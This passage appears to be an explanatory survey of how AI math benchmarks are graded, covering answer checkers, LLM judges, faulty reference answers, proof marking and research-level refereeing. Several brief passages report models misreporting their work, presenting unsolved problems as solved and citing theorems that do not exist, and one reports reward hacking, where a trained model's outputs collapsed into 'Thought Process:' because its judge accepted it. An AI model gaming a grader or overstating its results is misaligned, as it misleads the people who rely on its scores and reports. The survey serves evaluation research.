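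The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, while the false rejection rate is a share of the right answers, so the relation between them depends on the model's accuracy. If the checker accepts no wrong answers, a 38.5% share means that it rejects about 16% of the right answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and about 63% from a model that is right half the time.

Xu and colleagues sort the false rejections into seven classes, with 31 subclasses. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

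| Class | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Symbols | α, β | a, b |

Language was the largest class, followed by formatting and notation. Another language case is a riddle about whether a stopped clock or one that runs one minute slow is right more often. The reference answer is a full sentence and the model wrote "stopped", so better algebra would not help the program match them.

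Some of the classes require a choice about what to accept. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% as correct when the reference answer is 1.27%, but a teacher who asked for two decimal places would not. Writing a and b for α and β is harmless only if the problem hasn't already given a and b a meaning.

Huang and colleagues measured how often three popular rule-based checkers reject right answers. They ran the checkers on responses to problems from four datasets and used GPT-4o, whose verdicts closely matched human ones, to label each response right or wrong. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on a more difficult dataset. They also rejected more right answers from strong models than from weak ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hard problems that only strong models solve, which the rules handle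 badly. A rule-based checker can therefore understate a strong model's lead over a weak one.

### Comparison by a language model

A language model used as a checker, or *LLM judge*, can handle sentences, units and odd notation without a rule for each. Luong and colleagues built theirs, called AnswerAutoGrader, on Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested it against human marks on 800 responses. It accepted 1 of the 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of the 525 right ones, agreeing with the human marks 98.9% of the time. All the responses came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, so the error rates could be higher for models that present their answers differently.

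Other judges have done much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on 500 MATH problems in which an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The rule-based checker in the same experiment accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Some judges will accept a response that contains only a colon. When researchers submitted single symbols and stock opening phrases as answers, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

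This weakness is most serious when the judge also supplies the reward in training, because the model being trained has many chances to find it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept.

LLM judges also reject correct answers. Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, used GPT-4 to check answers to algebra problems and found that it marked expressions like √4 wrong when the expected answer was 2. Human reviewers overruled it, though rejecting √4 would be right if the problem asked students to simplify it. GPT-4's instructions did not address simplification and asked only for a True or False reply on whether one answer "equal[s] the same as" the other.

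Some teams use both rules and language models, because rules rarely accept a wrong answer and language models are better at recognizing unusual right ones. Huang and colleagues run a rule-based checker first and send only the rejected answers to a small language model. The combination accepted about 3 percentage points more of the right answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were right. Xu and colleagues trained their own small model, TinyV, for the second step, and using it to check answers during training added only 6% to the training time.

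Until August 2026, MathArena checked answers on ArXivMath, its research-level test, with a SymPy-based parser that the team had reviewed carefully. Dekoninck and colleagues explain that the parser became brittle as the problems got harder, and that people had to intervene more and more often. They now use an LLM judge to compare the final answer with the reference answer. On the responses to all earlier editions, the judge agreed with the correct mark 99.65% of the time, or about one error in 290 responses. The team had already settled those answers, and the August edition also introduced harder questions, so the error rate on new editions may differ.

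### From true accuracy to reported score

Let p be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of problems it gets right. Let β be the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects, and let α be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The model gets credit for a share 1 − β of its right answers and a share α of its wrong ones. So

reported score = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

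AnswerAutoGrader marked 8 of 525 correct answers wrong, so β is about 1.5%, and 1 of 275 wrong answers correct, so α is about 0.4%. At these rates, a model whose true accuracy is 80% would have a reported score of 0.8 × 0.985 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 78.9%. Because the estimate of β is based on only eight errors, its true value could plausibly be between 0.8% and 3%, which would put the reported score between 77.7% and 79.5%.

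The formula also works in reverse. Solving it for p gives

p = (reported score − α) / (1 − α − β).

Luong and colleagues report a score of 80.0% for their best model, Gemini Deep Think. If the judge's error rates on that model's answers are the same as in the test, the model's true accuracy was about 81.2%.

The next table applies the formula to AnswerAutoGrader and to the two checkers from the experiment on 500 MATH problems.

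| Checker | Reported score if truth is 20% | Reported score if truth is 80% | Reported score if truth is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerAutoGrader | 20.0% | 78.9% | 96.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 17.9% | 71.7% | 87.8% |
| Weak LLM judge | 43.6% | 73.8% | 82.8% |

False rejections matter most for strong models, while false acceptances matter most for weak models, which give many wrong answers that the checker can accept by mistake. The weak judge more than doubles the score of a model that is right 20% of the time.

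If the error rates are the same for every model, the reported scores stay in the right order as long as α + β is less than 1, although the gaps between them shrink. The order can change when the rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%, and the checker rejects 14% of A's right answers because of their format but only 2% of B's. With no false acceptances, A scores 68.8% and B 73.5%. Something like this happened to the DeepSeek and Qwen models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

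### Wrong reference answers

A checker that compares answers perfectly can still give the wrong mark if the reference answer is wrong. The formula above does not include this error, because α and β describe only how well the checker compares two answers. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score 97%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such errors in 15 older tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong according to the reference answer. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The resulting "platinum" versions are meant to make a score of 100% possible.

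In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. These make up 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%. One of the removed questions has ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty a sentence later. GSM8K's creators may have underestimated the error rate, at under 2%, because the workers whose answers they compared could all have read an unclear question in the same way. Of 270 high school mathematics questions from MMLU, Vendrow and colleagues removed only two, one of which is about a curve but leaves out its equations.

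*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) covers more of that benchmark. Its team labeled a subset of MMLU questions by hand by error type and traced questions to their original sources where possible. They called the share of faulty questions "non-negligible" and found the faults hard to correct automatically. The corrected subset is called MMLU-Redux.

Harder tests have similar problems. Dekoninck and colleagues review ArXivMath's questions and the models' responses, and later updates correct the errors they find. Tests in Lean have no reference answers, but badly translated theorems also distort their scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some theorems were trivially true, which raises scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

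### Why these errors matter most near saturation

Small marking errors distort the measured failure rate of a strong model more than that of a mediocre one. With AnswerAutoGrader's error rates, a model that fails on 50% of the problems appears to fail on 50.6%, while a model that fails on 2% appears to fail on 3.5%. Nearly half of the stronger model's apparent failures are therefore correct answers that the checker marked wrong. Wrong reference answers add more false failures.

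Grading errors matter more on small tests. The August 2026 edition of ArXivMath has only 57 questions, so the top model, at 96.5%, lost the equivalent of two. One wrong reference answer could account for half of that loss.

A high score can also be suspicious. Vendrow and colleagues note that leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, which is more than the share of sound questions in their sample. If 9% of the questions are faulty, a model with that score must match the reference answer on at least four of every nine faulty ones. Some of these matches occur because the model guesses what the writer of an unclear question meant. Others may come from contamination, since a model that has memorized the test can reproduce its wrong answers. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may reflect memorization instead of mathematical ability.

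Some of the last few errors on a saturated test can be the models' own. Vendrow and colleagues studied models of early 2025 on 15 tests and found that, on most of them, more than half of the apparent failures came from faulty questions or answers. On most of the tests, though, every model still made mistakes after these faults were corrected.

Checking disputed questions by hand takes less work as models improve, because there are fewer disputes. But this method can't find a wrong reference answer that every model reproduces, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as lower bounds.

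## What a correct final answer does not show

Even with a perfect answer checker and no faulty reference answers, a final-answer score gives only the share of problems for which a model produced the right answer. It leaves out how the model got there. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a good example of how much that can hide. It asks for all positive integers k such that

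(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n.

For n = 2 the three terms are 1, 2^k and 1, so the expression is (2^k + 2)/3. Powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on when divided by 3, so the expression is a whole number only if k is even. A solver who then tries k = 2 with n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets 1, 2, 5 and 14, and can reasonably answer "all even k". This answer is correct, but as with the IMO problem on pairs (a, b), the hard part is the proof.

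### Proof or Bluff: six olympiad problems marked by hand

The USAMO requires full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models its six 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release. They later added newer models, for a total of eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times. In the prompt, they told it that human judges would grade the result and that it should not skip important steps.

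Four judges marked the solutions, all former members of national IMO teams or finalists in their country's team selection. Two judges independently marked each solution out of seven points, so the six problems are worth 42 points in total. The USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote rubrics based on solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forums, which the judges had checked. The judges also practiced on three problems from 2024. The rubric for Problem 1, which is about the digits of n^k in base 2n, gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for choosing a large enough N.

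| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 21.7 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

All six models in the first round scored under 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team added afterward, scored about 25% and was the only model available before the problems became public to score above 5%. Almost all of the top four models' points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. The later models were not fully anonymous to the judges, which could have affected those models' scores, and six problems are too few to separate models with similar results. The team's statistical test separated the top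 four from the rest, with one borderline exception, but could not rank the models within either group.

The judges recorded the first serious error in each failed solution, which was most often faulty logic. In one attempt at Problem 2, Claude 3.7 showed that a certain quantity is zero for one index, wrote "Continuing this logic", and concluded that it is zero for every index. o3-mini often called an essential step trivial and moved on. Most models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. The models' algebra and arithmetic were generally good, except for the original DeepSeek-R1's.

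Some of the other faults look like habits from final-answer training. Models checked a few small cases and claimed that the pattern held in general, which is often enough to get a short answer right. On Problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its boxed answer, apparently on the assumption that the answer had to be an integer. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the team could not find anywhere, and did so in all four of its attempts at Problem 6. Petrov and colleagues suspect that this came from training with internet access.

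Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' answers almost always presented the problem as solved. The exceptions were two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

The low USAMO scores were a shock because models of this period did about as well as top human competitors on AIME. But the USAMO is a harder contest, so scores would have been lower than on AIME under any kind of marking. To isolate the effect of marking the reasoning, researchers have to mark both the answer and the reasoning in the same solutions.

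### Marking the answer and the reasoning in the same solutions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early study of this kind, used GSM8K. It defines the *trace error rate* as the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It reports this separately from the final-answer error rate because a program can easily filter out wrong answers but not bad reasoning behind a right answer. Such reasoning errors matter in teaching, for example, where a student needs to see correct steps. The trace error rate fell from 14.0% for the best earlier method to 3.4%, while the final-answer error rate fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, so a leaderboard that listed only final answers would have missed most of the improvement.

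These are grade-school problems, and the reasoning was much worse on olympiad problems. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 146 competition problems with short answers and had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write solutions. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and three reviewers in turn checked each judgment.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
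|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning (high school olympiads) | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

The models got 80.1% of the answers right and supported 39.7% of them with sound reasoning. None of the 13 right answers to IMO problems came with a valid argument. The students sorted the faults into types, including "solution by guess", for answers inferred from examples or a pattern. Reasoning counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a solution with one unjustified step counted the same as a pure guess. The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws, but its table gives that figure as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, and the counts match the table.

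Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap on problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the contest's problems are chosen (cited in Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*). Only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a fully correct solution, and none did for three other models.

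The gap also varies between models that look equally good by their answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, by Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), 13 judges with IMO-level experience marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. For one part of the corpus, which uses 112 final-answer problems from MathArena, they marked only solutions with the right final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When the team also required a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score, but o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which suggests that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time, much too rarely to explain the difference between the two models.

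These judges were more lenient than the graduate students because their instructions specified which omissions a correct proof could contain. This leniency may partly explain their smaller gap, along with the different models and problems. A rate of "flawed reasoning" therefore means little without the marking rule, and it also matters who did the marking. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26.28% of the right answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had flawed reasoning, but the judge was another language model, Claude.

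### Problems that have no short answer

Four of the six USAMO 2025 problems ask for a proof of a stated result. The other two ask for an answer, but neither would make a good final-answer question. The answer to Problem 5 can be guessed from one small case, as shown above. Problem 3 asks which of two players has a winning strategy, so a random guess would be right half the time. Most models argued for the wrong player.

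A benchmark designer can leave such problems out or rewrite them. Luong and colleagues did both for IMO-AnswerBench, their set of 400 short-answer problems, and this changed what the test measures. Most olympiad geometry problems require proofs, so the geometry problems in IMO-AnswerBench focus heavily on computing angles and side lengths.

This may make the models look better than they are. The geometry and algebra problems in IMO-AnswerBench have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels, and 11 of the 13 models scored higher on geometry than on algebra. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 proof problems at levels from junior high school to university. Geometry was among the subjects with the lowest scores, and algebra was among the highest. The problems were different and a language model marked the proofs, so the comparison is only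 suggestive. The marking was also very strict, and sometimes a proof was rejected for correctly using an unfamiliar theorem without proving it.

The USAMO solutions fit the same pattern. Nine of the 44 attempts at Problem 4, a geometry proof, were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations rather than the geometric insights that a person would look for. A test made of angle and length calculations therefore rewards the approach that models already tend to use.

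The skew extends beyond geometry. Final-answer problems can require a value or a count, but they can't directly require a proof that something is impossible or that two definitions are equivalent. Much of mathematics consists of statements like these.

### Partial progress and admitted failure

An answer checker gives full credit or none, while human markers can give credit for partial progress.

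In the USAMO results, most of the points earned by the seven weakest models were partial credit. These models wrote 168 solutions, of which only one, by Grok 3, earned all seven points. Based on the averages, they earned about 42 points in total, so about 35 of those were for incomplete work. Right-or-wrong marking would have given six of the seven models a score of zero. Even with partial credit, the differences between their scores were too small to rank them.

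Partial credit is more useful when models are good enough to come close to a full solution. In the marking guidelines for IMO-ProofBench, the proof-writing companion to IMO-AnswerBench, an almost correct proof with minor errors gets 6 points and a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results gets 1. An answer checker doesn't measure this difference, and it can score the weaker solution higher if only that one ends with the right answer.

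The checker also gives the same zero to a model that admits it is stuck and one that confidently gives a wrong answer, a difference that matters to anyone relying on the result. In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues analyzed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found only 114 in which the model said it couldn't solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, so it looks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at admitting failure, though worse on hidden gaps. Neither difference shows up in its final-answer score.

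Newer models are much better at making clear when an answer is a guess. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers on the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath as guesses. ArXivMath gives no credit for this, but MathArena separately tests whether models claim to have proved false statements, in BrokenArXiv.

### Recall of problems the model has seen

Researchers have tested for contamination by writing new problems that closely resemble the old ones. A model that scores much lower on the new set has probably learned the old problems and not only the skill they are meant to test.

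*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) presents GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems, which is evidence that those problems were in their training data. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the worst-affected model families could solve many of the new problems.

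Testers can also change the numbers in an existing problem. The answer to the GSM8K problem about Mrs. Lim's milk is (2m + e − d − r) × p, where m is the gallons from the first morning, e the gallons from that evening, d the drop in gallons the next morning, r the gallons left over and p the price per gallon. Changing m from 68 to 71 raises the answer from $616 to $637, so a model that repeats a memorized 616 will get it wrong. A template like this can generate any number of versions.

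*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applies this method to GSM8K problems and adds two harder sets, with one and two extra clauses in each question. Scores dropped significantly on both. The team thought harder arithmetic was an unlikely explanation, because the answers had about as many digits as those in the basic set. But longer questions also take more steps, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model had memorized the originals.

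A later re-analysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), found weaker evidence. It measures the arithmetic load of each question more carefully and concludes that switching to altered versions has no statistically significant effect. The results also changed with the format of the prompt. The re-analysis leaves out the newest models because it was meant to reproduce the original study. On grade-school problems, recall has clearly raised some models' scores, but tests with altered numbers don't by themselves show that most models rely on it.

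The same ambiguity affects olympiad problems. Luong and colleagues altered the problems in IMO-AnswerBench by rewording them, substituting variables, changing values or adding irrelevant details. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered versions. Some of that drop is probably because the models could no longer rely on recall, but some of the changes also made the problems harder. In one problem, for example, the team fixed a value of n to make the pattern harder to guess.

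Fresh problems avoid this difficulty. MathArena retires each edition of ArXivMath after three months. Models work without internet access because the source papers contain the answers. Dekoninck and colleagues find that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent. If models were learning the questions in training, they should score higher on the editions from before their release.

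### Short answers and proofs at IMO level

Luong and colleagues tested many of the same models on both IMO-AnswerBench and IMO-ProofBench. IMO-ProofBench has a basic set and an advanced set of 30 problems each, and human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The table gives the percentage of short answers that were correct on IMO-AnswerBench and the percentage of available points that the proofs earned on IMO-ProofBench.

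| Model | Short answers | Proofs, basic set | Proofs, advanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

GPT-5 scored 65.6% on short answers and 20.0% on the advanced proofs. The two benchmarks use different problems and marking, so the difference of about 46 points is not the share of answers that GPT-5 guessed or reached by bad reasoning. The short-answer problems are altered versions of older contest problems, while the advanced set has 18 new problems by IMO medalists, six disguised problems from IMO 2024 and six from USAMO 2025. Unlike the short answers, the proofs can earn partial credit.

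GPT-5 scored 59.0% on the basic proofs, 39 points higher than on the advanced proofs, though the format was the same. Gemini Deep Think did better on the basic proofs than on the short answers. The gap in scores between the short answers and the advanced proofs therefore reflects difficulty as well as format, and these results can't separate the two.

Comparing models with each other is safer, because they were all tested on the same two sets of problems. o3 and DeepSeek R1 differ by 0.3 points on short answers and by almost 17 on the advanced proofs. Gemini Deep Think leads GPT-5 by about 14 points on short answers and by about 46 on the advanced proofs. However, Google DeepMind used these benchmarks while developing Deep Think, which may have widened its lead.

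### The strongest models of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. The best recent models seem to have a much smaller gap between how often their answers are correct and how often their reasoning is.

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) asked models for rigorous solutions to 382 final-answer problems from MathArena and IMO-AnswerBench. A solution passed only if the final answer was right and every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems, so it gave a right answer with an incomplete solution on at most 6.6% of them. GPT-5.4 passed on 86.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 72.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60.7%. Their failures could be either wrong answers or incomplete solutions, so the same calculation gives limits too loose to be of much use for these weaker models.

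The checker was itself a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which passed only 41.1% of the problems when tested as a solver. The team compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions, resolved the disagreements by hand, and found that the checker was 93.5% accurate. Its 6.5% error rate is about as large as the 6.6% gap measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true gap could be somewhat bigger or smaller.

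The gap can also reopen when the instructions change. When the team told models to be as brief as possible, the median pass rate fell by 10.9 points, and one model's fell by 31.7. The models left out important steps or stated them without proof.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in physics. They examined solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a right final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, but the argument failed in a substantive way in only 2 of those 24 (about 1% of the 154). The share of right answers with flawed reasoning therefore depends on whether any false step counts as a flaw or only one that makes the argument fail. Physicists labeled most of the solutions, language models labeled all of them, and the lead author made the final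 decision on 16 of the 24, so the count depends partly on one person's judgment.

Scores on full proofs have also risen. MathArena has retired its test on the 2026 USAMO, along with its other competition tests, citing saturation and contamination.

### Whether final-answer scores still rank models well

Final-answer scores can overstate every model's reasoning and still rank the models correctly, which would be enough for many purposes. A developer choosing between two models needs to know which is better, and may not care whether either score is ten points too high.

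IMO-Bench gives this argument some support. For the 13 models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation between short answers and advanced proofs is about 0.83, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. But a developer is more likely to be choosing between models of similar quality, and for the seven models that scored between 60% and 74% on short answers, the correlation falls to about 0.32. This estimate is noisy because it uses only seven models and 30 proof problems, but it is consistent with the Open Proof Corpus, where three models with similar final-answer accuracy produced valid proofs at very different rates.

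In MathArena, Dekoninck and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models between scores on ArXivMath and scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level. They compared the two to check whether using a language model to write ArXivMath's questions had distorted the results, since human experts write FrontierMath's. The correlation is strong evidence that it had not.

The high correlation between the two tests is not evidence that final-answer scores track reasoning, because both tests check only final answers. A model that guesses well from small cases, or trusts a pattern without proving it, would gain on both. The correlation would be just as high if half of every model's right answers had no valid argument behind them. It is also weak evidence for the order of the best few models, because the 28 models vary widely in ability. To test whether final-answer scores track reasoning,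 researchers would need to compare them with marks for reasoning, preferably on the same problems.

The closest test on MathArena is ArXivLean, which requires a complete proof in Lean. In September 2026 the top three models ranked in opposite order on the two tests.

| Model | ArXivMath, September 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
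| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 17.0% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the weakest of the four on both final answers and formal proofs, but final answers didn't predict the order of the other three on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may owe its lead on ArXivLean to its coding ability. If so, part of the reversal reflects programming skill rather than mathematical reasoning. The September edition of ArXivLean also has only 53 problems, so the four-point difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon is a difference of two problems.

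## How experts grade written solutions

An expert has to read a solution to find out whether a valid argument supports a right answer. Mathematicians already had two ways of doing this. Olympiad markers award points against a marking scheme, while journal referees tell an editor whether a paper is correct and fit to publish. Benchmarks made of contest problems use olympiad-style marking, and First Proof, a project that began testing AI systems on unpublished research problems in 2026, uses journal-style refereeing.

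The steps are much the same in both cases. The organizers write a rubric, hide which system produced each solution, assign graders, collect independent marks, settle disagreements and publish the results.

### Writing the rubric

Organizers base a rubric on a solution they trust. Contest problems usually have published solutions, often several. For a research problem, the author's proof may be the only one, and a mistake in it would mislead graders just as a wrong reference answer misleads an answer checker. The First Proof team therefore has another mathematician referee each author's proof before it tests any AI system.

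On the olympiad scale of 0 to 7, experienced markers usually first decide whether the script contains an essentially complete solution. If it does, they start at 7 and deduct points for gaps. If it doesn't, they start at 0 and add points for real progress.

The IMO-ProofBench guidelines, written by Luong and colleagues, reflect this habit by describing only four marks: 7, 6 (almost correct), 1 (mostly incorrect) and 0. Because they describe nothing between 1 and 6, the marker mainly decides whether the proof is essentially correct. Two experts are more likely to agree on that than on whether half a proof deserves 3 points or 4.

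Experts marking IMO-ProofBench may still give any mark from 0 to 7, and some solutions deserve one in the middle. For example, in the IMO problem about pairs (a, b), a model might prove that ab + 1 divides both numbers for suitable large n but get no further. The invented rubric in the first section would give this solution 4, because it contains the hard idea but doesn't solve the problem. A mark of 1 would be too low, and 6 would be too high.

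### Hiding the author and assigning graders

Graders who know which company's model wrote a proof may read it more generously or more harshly, so organizers remove the names. A grader who marks several solutions may still recognize a model's style, and graders in a benchmark generally know that every solution came from a machine.

The choice of graders depends on the level of the problems. A former olympiad medalist can mark almost any olympiad problem, but university mathematics needs graders from several fields. *QEDBench* (2026), for example, covers proofs in ten subjects, including complex analysis, probability and graph theory. A research problem may have only a few dozen qualified graders in the world, and the problem's author is often the best judge of who they are.

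### Marking independently and settling disagreements

Having several experts mark each solution independently protects against slips. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus were each wrong an estimated 5% of the time. If three such judges vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but a subtle error that fools one specialist will often fool another, so the true gain is smaller.

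The IMO settles marks by negotiation. Each national team's leaders read their own students' scripts and propose marks. Coordinators appointed by the organizers read the same scripts and meet with the leaders to agree on a mark for each one. Each coordinator works on a single problem and follows a marking scheme that the team leaders approved beforehand. Because coordinators see scripts from many countries, they can give the same flaw the same deduction each time. If the two sides can't agree, senior coordinators review the case, and the assembled leaders make the final decision. This system keeps marks consistent even though the students' countries aren't hidden.

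In the journal model, referees make recommendations and an editor decides. The editor may overrule a majority.

In the last step, organizers publish the scores. If they also release the solutions and the graders' reasons, outsiders can contest a mark and calculate how often graders disagreed.

### First Proof's first round: no formal grading

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, so no model could have learned the proofs in training. For a week, anyone could try the problems with any AI system. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board, but there was no formal grading.

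Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that the organizers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet and often couldn't tell how much human guidance a system had received. The round therefore produced no reliable score. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an internal model's attempts at all ten problems, also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

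### The second round: 39 solutions and four verdicts

For the second round, in spring 2026, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

Contributors proposed problems that they had solved in at most eight pages, and agreed not to work or consult for AI companies while they took part. Gilbert, who contributed a problem, reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the group prepared about 20 problems. The contributors tried them on strong models that were set not to retain the data, and none of those models solved any of the ten that the organizers chose. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on a random sample of research problems.

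Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, returned nothing on Problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

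The problem authors suggested referees, and after several rounds of invitations the organizers had three for each problem, 30 in all. The editors gave each solution a random animal name and assigned it to two or three referees, with more for the solutions that looked intricate. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other mathematical questions but had to make their own judgments, and they gave most weight to correctness. Each chose one of four verdicts:

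- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining objections are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but repairing the flaw would take significant work.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two verdicts counted as passes, so whether a solution passed depended on the line between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where that line was, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had fixed the error or gap. The verdict was minor revisions if the referee would trust the fix without checking it, and major revisions otherwise. This replaces a vague question about the size of an error with one that a specialist can answer from experience.

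The editors added that a correct and comprehensible solution could not receive a verdict worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. They then read the reports and settled on one verdict for each solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
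| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Momus's score is hard to interpret because its developers found signs that a technical fault had corrupted at least four of its calls. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ProofCouncil with solving "six or seven" problems and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five, because some answers were close to the pass line.

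An answer checker could not have graded Problem 3, because no complete answer is known. The problem concerns a weighted sum of random variables, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and asks for which p the sum reaches its average with probability at least p. The authors' own proof covers only values of p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil's solution ruled out most larger values and proved the inequality for two infinite families of values, one of them apparently new. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

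### What the referees found

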